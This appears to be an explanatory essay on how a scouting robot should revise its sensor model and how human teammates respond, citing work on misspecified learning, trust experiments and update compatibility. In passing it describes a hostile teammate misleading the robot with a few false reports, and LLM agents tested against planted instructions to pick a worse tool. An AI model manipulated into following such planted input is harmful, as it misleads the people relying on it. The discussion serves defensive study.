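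Suppose the worker's true ability is 1, they think it is 2, and the true return is 1. With an effort of 1, they expect an output of 3 and get 2 on average, so they conclude that the return is only 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. If the best effort equals the believed return, they reduce their effort to 0.67. A return of 1 should then give an output of 2.67 by their reckoning, but they get 1.67 on average, so they lower their estimate to 1.67 ÷ 2.67 = 0.63. Effort and estimate both settle at about 0.62. At that point the worker's effort is the best choice given the estimate, and the estimate is the best fit to the output that this effort produces. Esponda and Pouzo call such a point a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*.

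A robot that overestimates its camera's accuracy could likewise attribute its errors to its surroundings and then act in ways that seem to confirm this. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extended the framework to agents whose actions change the state of the world, which is closer to a robot's situation.

The best response is to compare the model with data it was not fitted to. The robot that estimates 72% from injuries alone should expect alarms in 70% of buildings, but the dirty camera raises them in fewer than 25%. In a town of 15 buildings, that means three or four alarms instead of ten or eleven. If the robot's model were right, fewer than one in a thousand such towns would have four or fewer alarms.

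### A camera that the robot no longer uses

A robot that wrongly distrusts its camera may stop using it and so never discover the mistake, whereas one that wrongly trusts its camera will keep using it and find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They show that learners who repeat what has succeeded become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are.

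In a hypothetical group of a thousand robots, each has a healthy camera that misses 5% of gunmen. Each robot begins with a weak prior of one miss and one detection, so missing the first gunman raises its estimated miss rate to 67%, and it stops using the camera. About 50 robots do this and keep that estimate for good, because they collect no more camera data that could correct it. Almost all of the other 950 go on using the camera, and their estimates approach 5%. The average estimate across all the robots is about 8%, even though every robot calculated correctly.

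The bias can arise even if the robot keeps using the camera but relies on it less. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* generalises the effect to learners who use an option less when they think it is worse.

#### Giving up can be the best plan

A robot that plans perfectly can also get stuck. Suppose it scans a building only when it intends to rely on the result, and it values each building 10% less than the one before. Compared with wearing gear, relying on the camera loses 14 seconds per building if the camera is dead and saves 24.5 seconds if it works. The savings from a working camera over all future buildings are worth at most 24.5 ÷ 0.1 = 245 seconds today. If *q* is the probability that the camera is dead, relying on it can't be worthwhile when

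14q > 245(1 − q)

This is true when *q* is above about 95%, even if one scan would reveal the camera's condition with certainty. Three independent misses raise *q* to 99%. About one healthy camera in 8,000 misses the first three gunmen it encounters, so even a perfect planner would occasionally give up on a healthy camera. The planner would then collect no more evidence, so *q* would stay the same and it would make the same choice at every later building.

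In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who chooses from a fixed set of prices without knowing the demand. He proved that even an optimal seller may never learn the demand fully, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts. The result depends on the seller valuing later profits less than earlier ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that a standard optimal rule does lead to complete learning when the future counts as much as the present.

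Learners who only consider the next decision get stuck more easily. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller does not know whether a product sells with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p* at price *p*. If the seller is two-thirds sure of the second formula, the price with the highest expected revenue is 1. Both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so neither a sale nor a refusal can change the seller's estimate of which formula is right. The seller therefore keeps charging 1 and permanently loses 6% to 8% of the possible revenue.

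In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition for this trap when a learner has a finite set of possible reward models and always picks the option that currently looks best. The learner can get stuck if there is a *decoy*, a false model under which the best-looking option is actually inferior but performs exactly as the model predicts. In the scouting task, "the camera is dead" is a decoy. Under this model, gear looks best everywhere, and the model correctly predicts a loss of 40 seconds per building. They also show that a learner facing a decoy has some chance of never escaping, though this chance may be very small.

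The scout can easily guard against this by continuing to scan even when everyone is wearing gear. A single alarm would then show that a dead camera has recovered. If scanning takes too long, or if the suspected fault also causes false alarms, the robot needs occasional tests with a known answer.

### False reports and unlucky lessons

Even an honest teammate's mistakes can make the robot's model worse. Suppose people's reports are wrong 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, but the robot accepts every report as fact. Over 100 buildings, it would blame a healthy camera for about 1.4 real misses and 3.3 that never happened. It would then estimate the camera's miss rate at 15%, three times the true rate.

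A hostile teammate needs only two false reports to make a robot with a fault variable recommend gear everywhere. If the robot allows for a 5% error rate in the reports, the teammate needs three. The improvement is small because the robot still treats the reports as independent, even though they all come from the same liar.

Instead, the robot can include the teammate's honesty in its model, just as it included the lighting. Suppose that 4% of teammates report a gunman in every building and the rest are always right. After the camera reads "clear" and the teammate reports a gunman, the probability that the camera is dead is 14%. After this happens in three buildings in a row, the probability is 10%, because three gunmen in three buildings make the reports suspicious. The robot should then ask someone else to check. However, in a very dangerous town, an honest teammate would look like a liar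 under this approach.

*Robust Online Learning with Private Information* (2025) models hostile feedback as a repeated game between a learner and an environment that may adapt to it. Standard online learning methods don't protect the learner from an opponent who takes all the gains from their interaction, but a method can be designed to offer some protection and still learn optimally when the environment does not change.

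#### Agents that write their own lessons

False lessons can also arise without an attacker, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. Agents built on language models often write lessons after a task and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such chance failures affect these agents' later decisions.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of several hundred past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more failure could never make the better tool the worse choice. In one condition, the agent's previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson, the full success record and the previous result, and chose a tool for the next run.

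The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the failed run, but only 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. They had seen the same failure and the same record in both conditions, so the lesson led to more bad choices than the failure itself did. Nakayashiki measured an effect of 18 percentage points when the record did not state whether failures were independent and 4 points when it stated that they were. Without that information, switching tools was not clearly a mistake, since a recent failure might have signaled a continuing fault.

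The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and below 10 points in the others. Two of the models that passed on lessons from bad luck seldom followed a planted instruction to use the worse tool, so resistance to planted instructions may not protect an agent from its own bad lessons.

Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the share of wrong choices to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. The study is a single-author preprint, and the models named a tool but did not run it. Each model read one lesson once, so the results do not show what happens when lessons accumulate. Still, the design separates luck from decision quality unusually well. For the scout, the study suggests storing the miss and the conditions in which it happened, rather than a conclusion such as "do not trust the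 camera".

### From misses to false alarms

When the robot loses confidence in its camera, it makes fewer dangerous mistakes and more wasteful ones. This table gives the expected results for 100 buildings:

| Camera | Robot's advice | Injuries | Unneeded uses of gear | Average time lost per building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Follow the camera | 1.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 seconds |
| Healthy | Gear everywhere | 0 | 70 | 40 seconds |
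| Dead | Follow the camera | 30 | 0 | 54 seconds |
| Dead | Gear everywhere | 0 | 70 | 40 seconds |

The 22% threshold implies that an injury loses as much time as 4.5 uses of gear, so extra caution saves time if it causes fewer than 3.5 unneeded uses for each injury it prevents. The revision causes about 2.3 unneeded uses per injury prevented if the camera is dead, but about 44 if the camera is healthy.

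A supervisor who only counted injuries would think both revisions had worked, since injuries fall to zero either way. To notice the bad revision, the supervisor also has to count unneeded uses of gear, which requires someone to report what was in each building. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore the robot, which would make its justified warnings less useful.

In this example, the robot loses 14 seconds per building if it fails to make a needed revision and 24.5 seconds if it makes a mistaken one, so it should wait until it is 64% sure of a fault before revising. If injuries mattered more than the lost time, it should revise sooner.

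### What the remedies cost

To model correlated errors, the designers need to know which errors are likely to share a cause and how often that cause occurs. If they assumed that 0.4% of streets were dark instead of 4%, then after three misses in one street the robot would infer an 83% chance of a dead camera instead of 34%. The robot also needs misses in different places before it can be confident of a real fault. If its camera were dead, it would trust "clear" readings again at the start of the second street, and someone could get hurt.

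Scheduled tests take time whether or not anything has changed. A 20-second test with a dummy weapon before every fifth building adds an average of 4 seconds per building, or a tenth of the ten-minute mission over 15 buildings. Leaving a working camera unused adds 24.5 seconds per building, so frequent tests only make sense if the camera has a reasonable chance of recovering. Harrison and colleagues studied two versions of the short-sighted pricing policy, modified to learn deliberately. They found that with either version, the seller's total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the demand, stays below a fixed limit however long the selling continues.

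If a robot checked its model's fit after every town at the 5% significance level, it would reject a good model about once in 20 towns. Some errors also take time to detect. The robot that combined alarms and injuries expects about one injury in every four towns, while the dirty camera causes more than one per town. One injury would not be enough to reject the model, but the injuries from a few towns would be. The check would then show that the model is wrong, but not what to change.

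Limiting how fast the robot can revise its model protects it from bad luck and liars, but also delays justified revisions. Denrell and March likewise found that slower learning reduces the bias against good options but makes learners persist longer with bad ones. A Bayesian prior is a mild limit of this kind, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues see it as an advantage that the prior keeps a few data points from misleading the learner.

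A stricter limit might let each miss multiply the odds of a fault by at most three instead of 20. The robot would then change its advice after five misses instead of two. That makes it harder for a liar to mislead the robot, but if the camera is really dead and nobody wears gear, the three extra injuries use up nine of the mission's ten minutes. It would be safer to limit only the permanent change to the model. After a miss or two, the robot could advise gear as a temporary precaution, and wait for a test or a second witness before it revises the camera's miss rate.

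## How do people respond to a robot that explains itself and promises to learn?

A better model, with a more accurate miss rate, only helps the team if the teammate makes good use of the robot's advice. It won't help someone who has stopped listening, and someone who follows every recommendation will still get hurt at every miss. Wang, Pynadath and their colleagues used the scouting task to study when people listen to a robot and when they should. In experiments published between 2016 and 2022, they varied what the robot told people about its sensors, its confidence and its learning.

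### What made an explanation useful

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared four kinds of message. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 202 of them. Each person searched three towns of eight buildings with one version of the robot. Half of the versions were always right, while the other half had a camera that could not detect gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe but never raised a false alarm.

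Some robots gave only a verdict. Others added the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera, or the readings of all three sensors, or a confidence figure such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment". The robots with the faulty camera produced these results:

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Advice followed |
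|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 3.66 | 52% | 72% | 74% |
| Two sensor readings | 4.28 | 4.46 | 43% | 74% | 77% |
| Three sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 94% | 87% | 82% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 97% | 92% | 85% |

Two sensor readings did not help people decide. The camera could not see gunmen, so people got the same message whether or not one was in the building. Even a person who had worked out that the camera was broken could only respond by wearing gear everywhere. The microphone helped because it could pick up a suspicious conversation where the camera saw nothing. The confidence figure also fell when the sensors disagreed. An explanation improved decisions only if it differed between the robot's good and bad advice.

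When the robot was always right, the explanations had no significant effect. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* reports that people still ignored 7% to 12% of its advice, depending on the message. The paper, by Wang and colleagues, covers 140 people from what appears to be the same experiment, so its matching figures are not independent confirmation.

Two features of the study design may have made the useful explanations look more effective than they were. The researchers added these explanations in a second round, after giving participants two sensor readings had little effect, so the comparison with a bare verdict is partly a comparison between rounds. Also, the 18 people whose data were incomplete had all worked with robots that gave explanations. If impatient or confused participants were more likely to drop out, the people who remained would have made better decisions anyway.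 The gap between 52% and 97% of missions completed is probably too large for either problem to explain, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### The 2018 experiment

Wang and colleagues' experiment, which ended with the proposal to let the robot revise its model, used different people and a different design. They analysed data from 61 students at a US military school, with an average age of 19. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, each mission with a different version of the robot, in an order that varied between students. The versions covered every combination of three features: whether the robot gave a confidence figure, whether it promised to learn, and whether it had the body of a dog or of an ordinary wheeled robot. The robot judged 12 of the 15 buildings correctly in every mission.

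The confidence figure changed all five of the main measures, each with a *p*-value of .001 or less:

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Compliance (advice followed) | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

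Wang and colleagues take 78.9%, which is close to the robot's 80% accuracy, as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the match proves little by itself. Someone who followed a random 80% of the advice would make the right decision only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The two percentages together show which advice people ignored. The averages imply that students given a bare verdict followed practically all of the wrong advice and about 86% of the right advice. Students given a confidence figure followed about 35% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice, so most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong advice.

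If the faulty robot in the 2016 experiment was right 80% of the time, then by the same calculation the online participants followed about 56% of its wrong advice and 79% of its right advice when it gave only a verdict. When it added a confidence figure, they followed 32% of the wrong advice and 98% of the right advice. They had been too sceptical and the students too trusting, and the confidence figure helped both groups. Compliance rose in one experiment (though not significantly) and fell in the other, so it would be a mistake to judge an explanation by whether it makes people more obedient.

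#### How people used the number

Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, examined the same experiment person by person. Four buildings in the second mission were dangerous. The robot detected the chemicals in one and declared it unsafe with 86% confidence. It missed the gunmen in the other three and called each safe with 63% confidence, but when it correctly called a building safe, its confidence was 96% or 97%. Participants could have avoided every injury by wearing protective gear whenever the robot called a building unsafe or was less than 80% confident that it was safe.

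A robot that is 63% confident that a building is safe puts the chance of danger at 37%, well above the 22% at which gear starts to save time. If saving time were the only goal, the robot should have recommended gear. Its teammates could do better than the robot by using its probability and ignoring its verdict.

Pynadath and colleagues found four common patterns of behaviour and matched each mission to the nearest one. The table gives the shares across all missions, along with the time that each pattern would lose in the second mission under the rules of the task:

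| Pattern | Advice followed, second mission | Time lost, second mission | Share of missions, verdict only | Share of missions, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all advice | 15 of 15 | 580 seconds | 65% | 4% |
| Ignore only the wrong advice | 12 of 15 | 160 seconds | 4% | 59% |
| Follow only very confident advice | 11 of 15 | 300 seconds | under 1% | 23% |
| Never wear gear | 14 of 15 | 720 seconds | 31% | 14% |

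Without a confidence figure, no student matched the best pattern exactly. A few came close, which Pynadath and colleagues attribute to luck. The students knew the robot made mistakes but could not tell when.

The people who followed only very confident advice seem to have ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below about 90%. That protected them from the gunmen, but it also led them to disregard the warning about chemicals, because the robot was only 86% sure. They applied the same rule to "safe" verdicts and warnings, but wearing gear is usually the right response when either is uncertain, since even a 30% chance of danger justifies the delay of putting it on.

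### Better decisions and worse diagnosis

After each mission, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. They did worse when the robot had said how confident it was, although they reported understanding the robot better. Wang and colleagues suggest that students given a confidence figure relied on it without asking where the recommendation came from, while the others had to learn from the robot's errors and tried to work out what was wrong as they did so.

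This explanation is plausible because choosing gear and finding a fault require different information. To choose gear, a person needs to know that a "safe" verdict is doubtful, and a figure of 63% is enough for that. To find the fault, they need to notice that the doubtful verdicts all involve gunmen and that the camera never detects any, but the figure includes no information about the camera.

However, the diagnosis score is a rough measure, because it came from a single question marked 0 or 1. The right answer to that question is also not obvious, because the two papers describe the fault differently. Wang and colleagues say that the audio and video processing was faulty, but Pynadath and colleagues say that the microphone worked perfectly. Scores were low both with and without the confidence figure, so neither group understood the problem well.

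It is also unclear whether people must give up one kind of understanding for the other. In the 2016 study, three sensor readings helped people make good decisions and contained enough information to identify the camera as the faulty part. But nobody tested whether people who heard all three readings could name that part. The researchers asked only how well people felt they understood the robot, and that feeling may not reflect their ability to diagnose the fault, since in the 2018 study it rose while the diagnosis score fell.

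The gap in diagnosis matters more once a robot can revise its model. In 2018, the confidence figure was useful because the robot's model gave enough weight to the evidence that contradicted the camera. If the model had overrated the camera, the robot might have called the same buildings safe with 95% confidence, and a person who relied on that figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

A justified revision can also disrupt a rule that has worked well for a teammate. In the running example, correcting the camera's miss rate lowers the robot's confidence after a "clear" reading from 98% to 88% without changing its advice. A teammate who ignores advice given with less than 90% confidence would start wearing gear in every building with a "clear" reading.

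### A promise to learn

In half of the 2018 missions, the robot promised to update its algorithms after each mistake. Wang and colleagues took the idea from research on trust within organisations, where admitting a mistake and promising to improve can restore trust under some conditions.

The promise had no significant main effect on trust, felt understanding, diagnosis, compliance or correct decisions. There was a hint that it affected trust in robots that gave no confidence figure:

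| | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, verdict only | 2.86 | 3.13 |
| Trust, verdict with confidence | 5.09 | 5.05 |

The interaction between promise and explanation had a *p*-value of .054, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Wang and colleagues call it marginal in their results but significant in their discussion, and "marginal" is the better description. Even if the effect is real, a gain of 0.27 points on a seven-point scale is small compared with the 2.08 points associated with the confidence figure.

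The promise to learn may have led some individuals to make worse decisions. Each person received confidence figures in four missions, two with the promise and two without. Pynadath and colleagues found three people who made perfect decisions in both missions without the promise and made errors in both missions with it. They reported nobody with the opposite pattern. Three people are too few to establish an effect, especially as the researchers looked for such groups after the experiment, and eleven others were perfect in all four missions. Still, Pynadath and colleagues advise against such messages unless the robot can learn as promised.

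The experiment reveals little about how people respond to actual learning, because the robot never changed during a mission. The students then moved on to what they believed was a different robot, so they couldn't find out whether the first one had learned as promised. It was reasonable to ignore the promise, since the promise didn't help them with the next building and they already knew about the mistake, having just walked into the danger.

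Even if a promise to learn did raise trust, it would not necessarily help the team. In the 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people were told in advance why an automated aid might fail. The explanation worked like an excuse, and people trusted the aid more even though it was unreliable. If the scouting robot's promise made its teammate more willing to accept "safe" verdicts before the camera had improved, there would be more injuries.

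### A robot that reported what it had learned

Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, followed up with a robot that learned during the mission. Participants from Mechanical Turk searched 45 buildings with one of three versions of the robot. The first gave only its verdict, the second added the sensor readings behind it, and the third also reported what it had learned after an error.

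The robot used model-free reinforcement learning, so it was learning a policy rather than a decision model. It represented its current policy as a *decision tree*, a series of questions about the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. It used the path through the tree to explain each recommendation, and any changes to the tree after an update to explain what it had learned.

In some of these reports, the robot said that nothing visible would change. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which the robot admits a wrong estimate, says that it has updated its parameters, and adds that it will give the same recommendation for the same readings in future. This is more useful than the 2018 promise because it tells a teammate who has just been hurt after a "safe" verdict to expect the same verdict from the same readings.

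People who received the learning reports followed the robot's advice significantly more often than people in the other two groups and made significantly more correct decisions. Gurney and colleagues say the effect seemed to come from advice to go without protective gear. Hearing about the robot's learning apparently made people more willing to accept a "safe" verdict, which saves time if the robot is right and leads to injury if it is wrong.

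The effect was probably modest. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed data from 148 participants in this experiment. The kind of explanation accounted for about 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot after the first building.

Following the robot more often would also have improved people's decisions, even if they had become no better at spotting its errors. The robot made five mistakes in 45 buildings, so a person who always followed it would have made 40 correct decisions. The participants averaged about 29. Their main problem was ignoring good advice, so any message that encouraged them to follow the robot would have helped. In 2018, by contrast, the students improved by following the robot less often and choosing better when to follow it.

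The experiment also does not show how people respond to seeing a robot improve. The sensor readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so all participants saw the same successes and failures whichever version they had. This let the researchers isolate the effect of being told about learning. To measure the effect of the improvement, they would have needed a comparison with a robot whose advice did not get better.

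A robot that learns may struggle to earn people's trust. Wang and colleagues report that Desai and colleagues found that early drops in a robot's reliability reduced people's trust more than later ones. A robot that improves with experience tends to make its mistakes early, so its teammate may lose confidence in it just before it becomes reliable.

In the learning experiment, the robot made its first mistake in the sixth building. People who followed its next recommendation later followed about 19 percentage points more of its advice than people who did not, after adjusting for the kind of explanation. If a teammate does not follow the recommendation right after a mistake, the robot therefore has an early sign that they may disregard its later advice. This does not prove that the first mistake caused the difference, because people who were already inclined to follow the robot would do so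 both right after the mistake and later.

### Misses and false alarms

Misses and false alarms give people reasons to change different habits. After a miss, a sensible teammate should hesitate before entering a building without gear when the robot calls it safe. After several false alarms, they may stop putting on gear when the robot warns them. The overall compliance rate combines both habits, so it can hide a serious problem with either.

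In the second mission in 2018, for example, the robot gave 14 "safe" verdicts and one warning. A person who never wore gear ignored the only warning but still followed 14 of the 15 recommendations, a compliance rate of 93%. The person who made every decision correctly had a compliance rate of 80%. To detect problems like this, experimenters need to report how often people accept "safe" verdicts separately from how often they heed warnings.

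The robots in the 2016 and 2018 experiments only missed dangers, so their results cannot show how people respond to false alarms. The learning robot made two deadly mistakes and three harmless ones. Under the rules of the task, the deadly mistakes would be misses and the harmless ones false alarms. Because every participant experienced the same five mistakes in the same order, the effects of the two kinds cannot be separated. Separating them would require an experiment with two equally accurate robots, one that only missed dangers and another that only raised false alarms.

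That comparison would matter for model revision, because a robot that lowers its estimate of its camera's reliability will have fewer misses but more false alarms. The 2018 students were reluctant to wear protective gear even though every warning they received was justified. When the robot gave no confidence figures, their behaviour was closest to never wearing the gear in 31% of missions, so they might well have ignored extra warnings.

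### What trust ratings measure

Most of these experiments asked people how much they trusted the robot. The answers partly reflect how well the people themselves had done. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang and colleagues analysed 105 people who worked with the faulty robot for three missions. Their trust was more closely related to how many correct decisions they had made than to how often they had followed the robot:

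| Mission | Correlation of trust with advice followed | Correlation of trust with correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −.01 | .26 |
| 2 | .24 | .35 |
| 3 | .28 | .54 |

People who ignored the robot's wrong recommendation and then followed its next, correct one reported the most trust. Those who followed both trusted it less. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on knowing when the robot is right than on believing that it is right.

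In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney and colleagues argue that people were giving the robot credit for their own good choices. They compared people who had received the same advice from the same kind of robot and adjusted for how often they had followed it. In data from the 2016 experiment, people rated the robot's benevolence about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional correct decision they had made out of 24. Those who had made more correct decisions also rated its integrity higher, although the robot had behaved identically.

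Both accounts could be partly true. Attentive people may understand the robot better, make better decisions and also rate it more highly, which would produce the same correlations without any bias. Either way, the rise in trust from 2.99 to 5.07 in the 2018 experiment cannot be read simply as an opinion about the robot's ability, which was the same in every mission. The students also made fewer mistakes when they were given a confidence figure.

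General questionnaires about trust predicted behaviour even less well. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney and colleagues tested a common 12-item survey that asks how readily a person trusts other people. It did not predict compliance in the 2016 or 2018 data. In the learning experiment, people who scored one point higher followed about 5 percentage points less of the robot's advice. A person's first decision to follow or ignore the robot was a better predictor than the survey in all three data sets.

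However, people's behaviour reveals only some of what they think. In the 2018 data, Pynadath and colleagues tried to predict each person's survey answers from those of the people who had behaved most similarly. On whether the robot was capable, this method was more accurate than a prediction based on everyone's answers for more than 80% of people. On how well people understood the robot's decisions and sensors, it was more accurate for only about two-thirds. A robot that watches its teammate can therefore estimate fairly well how capable the teammate thinks it is, but it may not notice that the teammate has misunderstood how it works.

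### How far the results extend

The participants made their decisions in a web browser, and the worst result of an error was a delay. Pynadath and colleagues suspect that this is why three students never wore gear. Putting it on meant a real wait to avoid an imaginary injury. Wang and colleagues cite work by Salem and colleagues, who found that people went along with an incompetent robot when the consequences were somewhat trivial. People in real danger might heed more warnings and check "safe" verdicts more carefully.

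The participants were also unlike experienced teams. The 2018 participants were young students at one school who took part for course credit. Only one of the 202 online participants in 2016 was on active military service. None worked with the robot for more than a few hours, and some reactions changed quickly even in that time. In their first mission, the students rated their trust in the dog-like robot at 3.58 on average and in the wheeled robot at 4.39. From the second mission onwards, the robot's body no longer made a significant difference to trust.

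Practice with the task also affected the students' behaviour. None of the 72 students who completed the first mission followed all of the robot's advice, but 11 of 68 did so in the second. The number who made every decision correctly rose from 8 in the second mission to between 16 and 19 in each of the last four. The students had been told that each robot was new, yet they apparently applied what they had learned from earlier ones. If a robot changed between missions, that experience could become a disadvantage, because its teammates would be using rules they had learned from its old behaviour.

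All these results come from one research group and variations of one simulated task. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar limitation in the wider field, where researchers have seldom tested explanations systematically in the standard tasks for human-agent teams, and the few who have studied explanations in collaborative settings have used their own tasks. It is therefore hard to tell which findings would hold for another robot and which depend on details such as a confidence figure that fell to 63% at every miss.

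## What should a robot tell its teammates when its model changes?

A team can perform worse after its robot's model becomes more accurate, because the teammate's habits fit the old model. Someone who has worked with the scouting robot may have learned to follow its advice in houses and ignore it in smoky workshops. If a revision fixes the errors in workshops but adds a few in houses, the robot may be right more often overall, but a teammate who keeps those habits will ignore good advice in workshops and follow the new errors in houses. The robot could help by telling the teammate which habits to drop, provided it has no reason to mislead them.

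### How a better robot can make a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with an online game. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or have the right one computed. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

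Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right. Teams did better with the first update than with no update. They did worse with the second than with no update, despite Marvin's higher accuracy, because the workers had to relearn where it failed.

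Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right:

C = (cases that both systems get right) ÷ (cases that the old system gets right)

Suppose the old scouting robot is right about 80 of 100 buildings. The new one is right about 85, but these include only 70 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5%. It makes ten new errors, all in buildings where the teammate had learned to rely on the robot. It also corrects 15 old errors, but a teammate who has learned to ignore the robot in those buildings won't benefit at first.

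In the game, a worker who knew exactly where the old system failed would earn 80 × 4 cents = $3.20 per 100 objects. If they kept the same habits after the update, they would earn 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, or $1.20, rising to $3.40 once they had learned the new pattern. Compared with before the update, the worker therefore loses $2.00 per 100 objects while the old habits last and gains 20 cents per 100 afterwards. They would have to sort 1,000 objects using the new pattern to make up for 100 sorted with the old habits.

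Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. The new classifiers all performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A scout that changes one miss rate after a few encounters would probably score higher, because its model changes much less.

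To make updates more compatible, the researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss *L*:

L_c = L + λD

*D* is the same loss, counted only on the examples that the old classifier got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, an error on those examples counts twice as much as an error elsewhere. The researchers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user. This makes sense because a new error disrupts only people who relied on the system in such cases.

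However, a robot should not always maximise compatibility. Suppose the scout's camera is dead and always reads "clear". Before revising its model, the robot calls every building safe and is right about the 70 in 100 that are empty. After the revision, it advises gear everywhere and is right only about the 30 that hold gunmen. Accuracy falls from 70% to 30% and compatibility is zero, but the team loses 40 seconds per building instead of 54. The score counts a wasted use of gear and an injury as equally bad, so designers of a scout would need to weight errors by their consequences.

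### What the robot can disclose

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system. His example is a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets different diagnoses. Two copies of a system can also come to disagree if each hospital updates its own copy with local data. Similarly, two scouts that learned in different towns might give opposite advice about the same building. The newer or more experienced scout is not necessarily right, so a teammate needs some way to judge the change.

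Suppose that the camera misses 6 of 20 dummy targets in a test and the robot raises its assumed miss rate from 5% to 30%. As before, 30% of buildings in most of the town hold gunmen, but in the market district 60% do. The robot could disclose four things:

| What the robot discloses | Sample message |
|---|---|
| Its current confidence | "The camera reads clear. I am 88% confident that this building is safe." |
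| The changed probability | "I used to assume that my camera misses 5% of gunmen. I now assume 30%." |
| The evidence for the change | "In today's test, my camera missed 6 of 20 dummy targets." |
| The decisions that will differ | "In the market district, I will now advise gear even after a clear reading. Elsewhere my advice stays the same." |

The confidence figure is enough to decide whether to wear gear in one building, but it can mislead a teammate whose habits depend on the old figures. For example, a teammate who ignores any advice with less than 90% confidence would now wear gear after every "clear" reading. Outside the market, that loses 18.5 seconds more per building than following the advice. The message about decisions could prevent this, because it says that the old habit of following the advice still works there.

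An engineer deciding whether to clean the lens would want to know the changed probability. The evidence lets them check whether the robot has revised its model too much after too few observations. Six misses in 20 are compatible with any true miss rate between about 12% and 54%, so the engineer might ask for more tests before accepting 30%.

The robot can find the decisions that will differ by running its old and new models on the same cases and comparing the resulting advice. After a "clear" reading, the advice differs only where between about 48% and 84% of buildings hold gunmen. Below that range the robot wouldn't advise gear under either model, and above it the robot would advise gear under both. The scout that learned during its mission in the 2022 experiment could find such changes by comparing two decision trees. A robot that plans with a POMDP has no such tree, so it has to compare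 cases instead.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a well-known guide to choosing what an agent should show. It has three levels: what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, how it reasons, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. In the scouting task, the verdict belongs to the first level, the readings and the miss rate to the second, and the confidence figure to the third. The model was designed to describe an agent as it is now, but after a revision a teammate also needs to know what has changed at each level. Outside the market, for example, the verdicts are the same as before, but the reasoning behind them is different and the risk is higher.

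### Finding the smallest correction

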